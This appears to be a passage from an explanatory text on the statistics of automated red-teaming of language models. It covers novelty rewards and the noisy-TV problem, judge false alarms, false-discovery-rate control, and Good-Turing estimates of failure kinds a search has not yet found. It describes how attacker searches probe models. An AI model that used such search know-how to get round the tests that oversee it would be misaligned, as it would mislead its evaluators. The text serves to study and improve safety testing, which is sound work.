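A search with no list of categories has to reward novelty in general, so it can end up rewarding random noise, which is always new. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. If an agent is rewarded for seeing things it can't predict, and its maze contains a television showing random static, it may stop in front of the screen and never explore the rest. With an untrained summary, Never Give Up's agent similarly moved back and forth between two squares because the changing wall colours kept earning it rewards.

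Language models can produce a lot of meaningless random variation. Suppose a search stores replies by their wording and finds a prompt that asks for a random six-digit number. If the target picks evenly among the million possible replies, counting leading zeros, 1,000 requests will produce about 999.5 different replies on average. Nearly every attempt then earns the full reward for novelty, even though none of them reveals anything.

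One remedy is to reward results that change an observer's beliefs, rather than results that are merely unpredictable. An observer who knows that a sequence is random can't predict the next number, but seeing it doesn't change any beliefs. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses this change in belief, known as *Bayesian surprise*, to search for scientific hypotheses in datasets, with a language model as the observer. It found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than other search methods did. In a study with human participants, about two thirds of those hypotheses also surprised people. That is encouraging, but the agreement was only partial, and the subject was science rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

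Errors by the judge are another kind of noise. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a true failure, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of harmless replies. In 1,000 attempts, it will flag one true failure and about 20 harmless replies, so about 95% of the replies it flags will be harmless.

A second judge with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about 0.4 per 1,000 attempts if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If both made the same mistakes, all 20 would remain. The silly examples from Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven attacker suggest that a novelty bonus can add to the false alarms.

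Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). They looked at claims about patterns of behaviour, not single examples. One such claim might be that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words over 20% of the time. Language models searched for patterns using methods adapted from earlier work, including work by Perez and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method.

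Their basic remedy spends half the budget on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them with fresh queries. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the pattern weren't real. The program converts it into a measure of evidence, for example

E = 1 / (2√p),

and ranks the patterns by E. With K patterns and a target false share of α, it accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which k times the kth-highest E is at least K/α. With 20 patterns and a target of 10%, that threshold is 200. A p-value of 0.0001 gives an E of 50, so four such patterns would pass together, but a pattern on its own would need a p-value of about 0.000006.

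This brought the share of false patterns down to around the 10% target, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of them with a version that adjusts the threshold to the number of patterns it tests. Both versions can only test patterns that a model has already proposed, so they make the list of discoveries more reliable but don't widen the range of patterns the search considers.

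### What it means when new kinds stop appearing

A search that stops finding new kinds of failure may have found them all, or it may be unable to write the prompts that would reveal the rest. It may also be merging different kinds under one description, or using a judge that doesn't recognise new ones. Any of these could explain why Bhatt and colleagues' experiment levelled off at four kinds.

Statistics can at least help to estimate whether carrying on with the same search is worthwhile. Böhme borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen. The *Good-Turing estimate* of that chance is

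number of kinds seen exactly once / number of attempts.

To see why, we can remove one attempt at random from the record. Its kind is missing from the rest only if the search saw that kind exactly once, so the formula gives the chance that this happens. If all the attempts are independent and come from the same distribution, the next attempt is statistically like the removed one and has roughly the same chance of being of a new kind.

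Böhme ran AFL on a program that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gave an estimate of about 0.000007, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. AFL's own display was a poorer guide because it showed the time since the last new path, which fluctuated.

The estimate needs a lot of data before it can guarantee much. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, its error after N independent samples is no more than

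1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

At 95% confidence, this worst-case limit is about 16 percentage points after 1,000 samples and 1.6 points after 100,000. The estimate is often much closer than that, but a tester who sees nothing new in 1,000 attempts can't use the limit to conclude that new kinds are rarer than one in a hundred.

The formula can also go badly wrong when one attempt reveals several things at once, as a long transcript might. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an imaginary program in which the 100th run enters a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, the typical error of this version was a fifth of the original's. Testers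 of language models could likewise count the transcripts that contain a failure seen exactly once, rather than the failures themselves.

### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

The removed attempt can stand in for the next one only if the search keeps sampling in the same way. In the earlier example of a chatbot with two weaknesses, an attacker that makes almost only attacks of kind A finds 600 failures in 1,000 attempts, all of one kind. No kind of failure has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is nearly correct for this attacker, because its next attempt will almost certainly be another attack of kind A, but it isn't evidence that B doesn't exist.

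The estimate can also be too low for a search that is going well. A fuzzer that stores an input from a new region of the code starts to explore around it, and becomes much more likely to find bugs that were almost out of reach. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this *adaptive bias*.

Böhme's image-reading program shows the effect. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within about one percentage point, so the method was usually accurate but occasionally missed a large jump in coverage.

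Estimates of the total number of paths were also unstable. The formula Böhme used adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. It gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. When the display estimated coverage at 98% after a day, AFL had found only about 94% of the paths it would find that week.

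Testers could get a more meaningful estimate if they stopped the attacker from learning, drew a fresh set of independent attempts from it, and applied the formula to those alone. The estimate would still apply only to that attacker, so to learn what users are likely to encounter, testers would have to sample from ordinary use.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a method for certifying that further testing is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure, described in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The method stays valid even if testers check the result after every session and stop when they like it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a model had identified failures and sorted them into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a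 new kind. When a cheap automatic judge did most of the labelling, the testers needed only 896 reliable labels but had to examine 8,943 sessions to allow for the judge's mistakes.

Their method can handle some adaptive testing, but only if the testers know how their sampling differs from ordinary use. If database tasks make up 2% of ordinary use and 20% of the tests, a new failure on a database task counts for a tenth as much as it would if the tests matched ordinary use. An evolved prompt usually has no known probability of turning up in ordinary use, so testers can't weight its failures this way.

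Li and colleagues also warn that a small chance of meeting a new kind of failure does not mean the risk is small. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million sessions has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, and it barely changes the probability that the method estimates. Finding it would take a search that targets unlikely failures, but testers would have no comparable estimate of what that search had missed.
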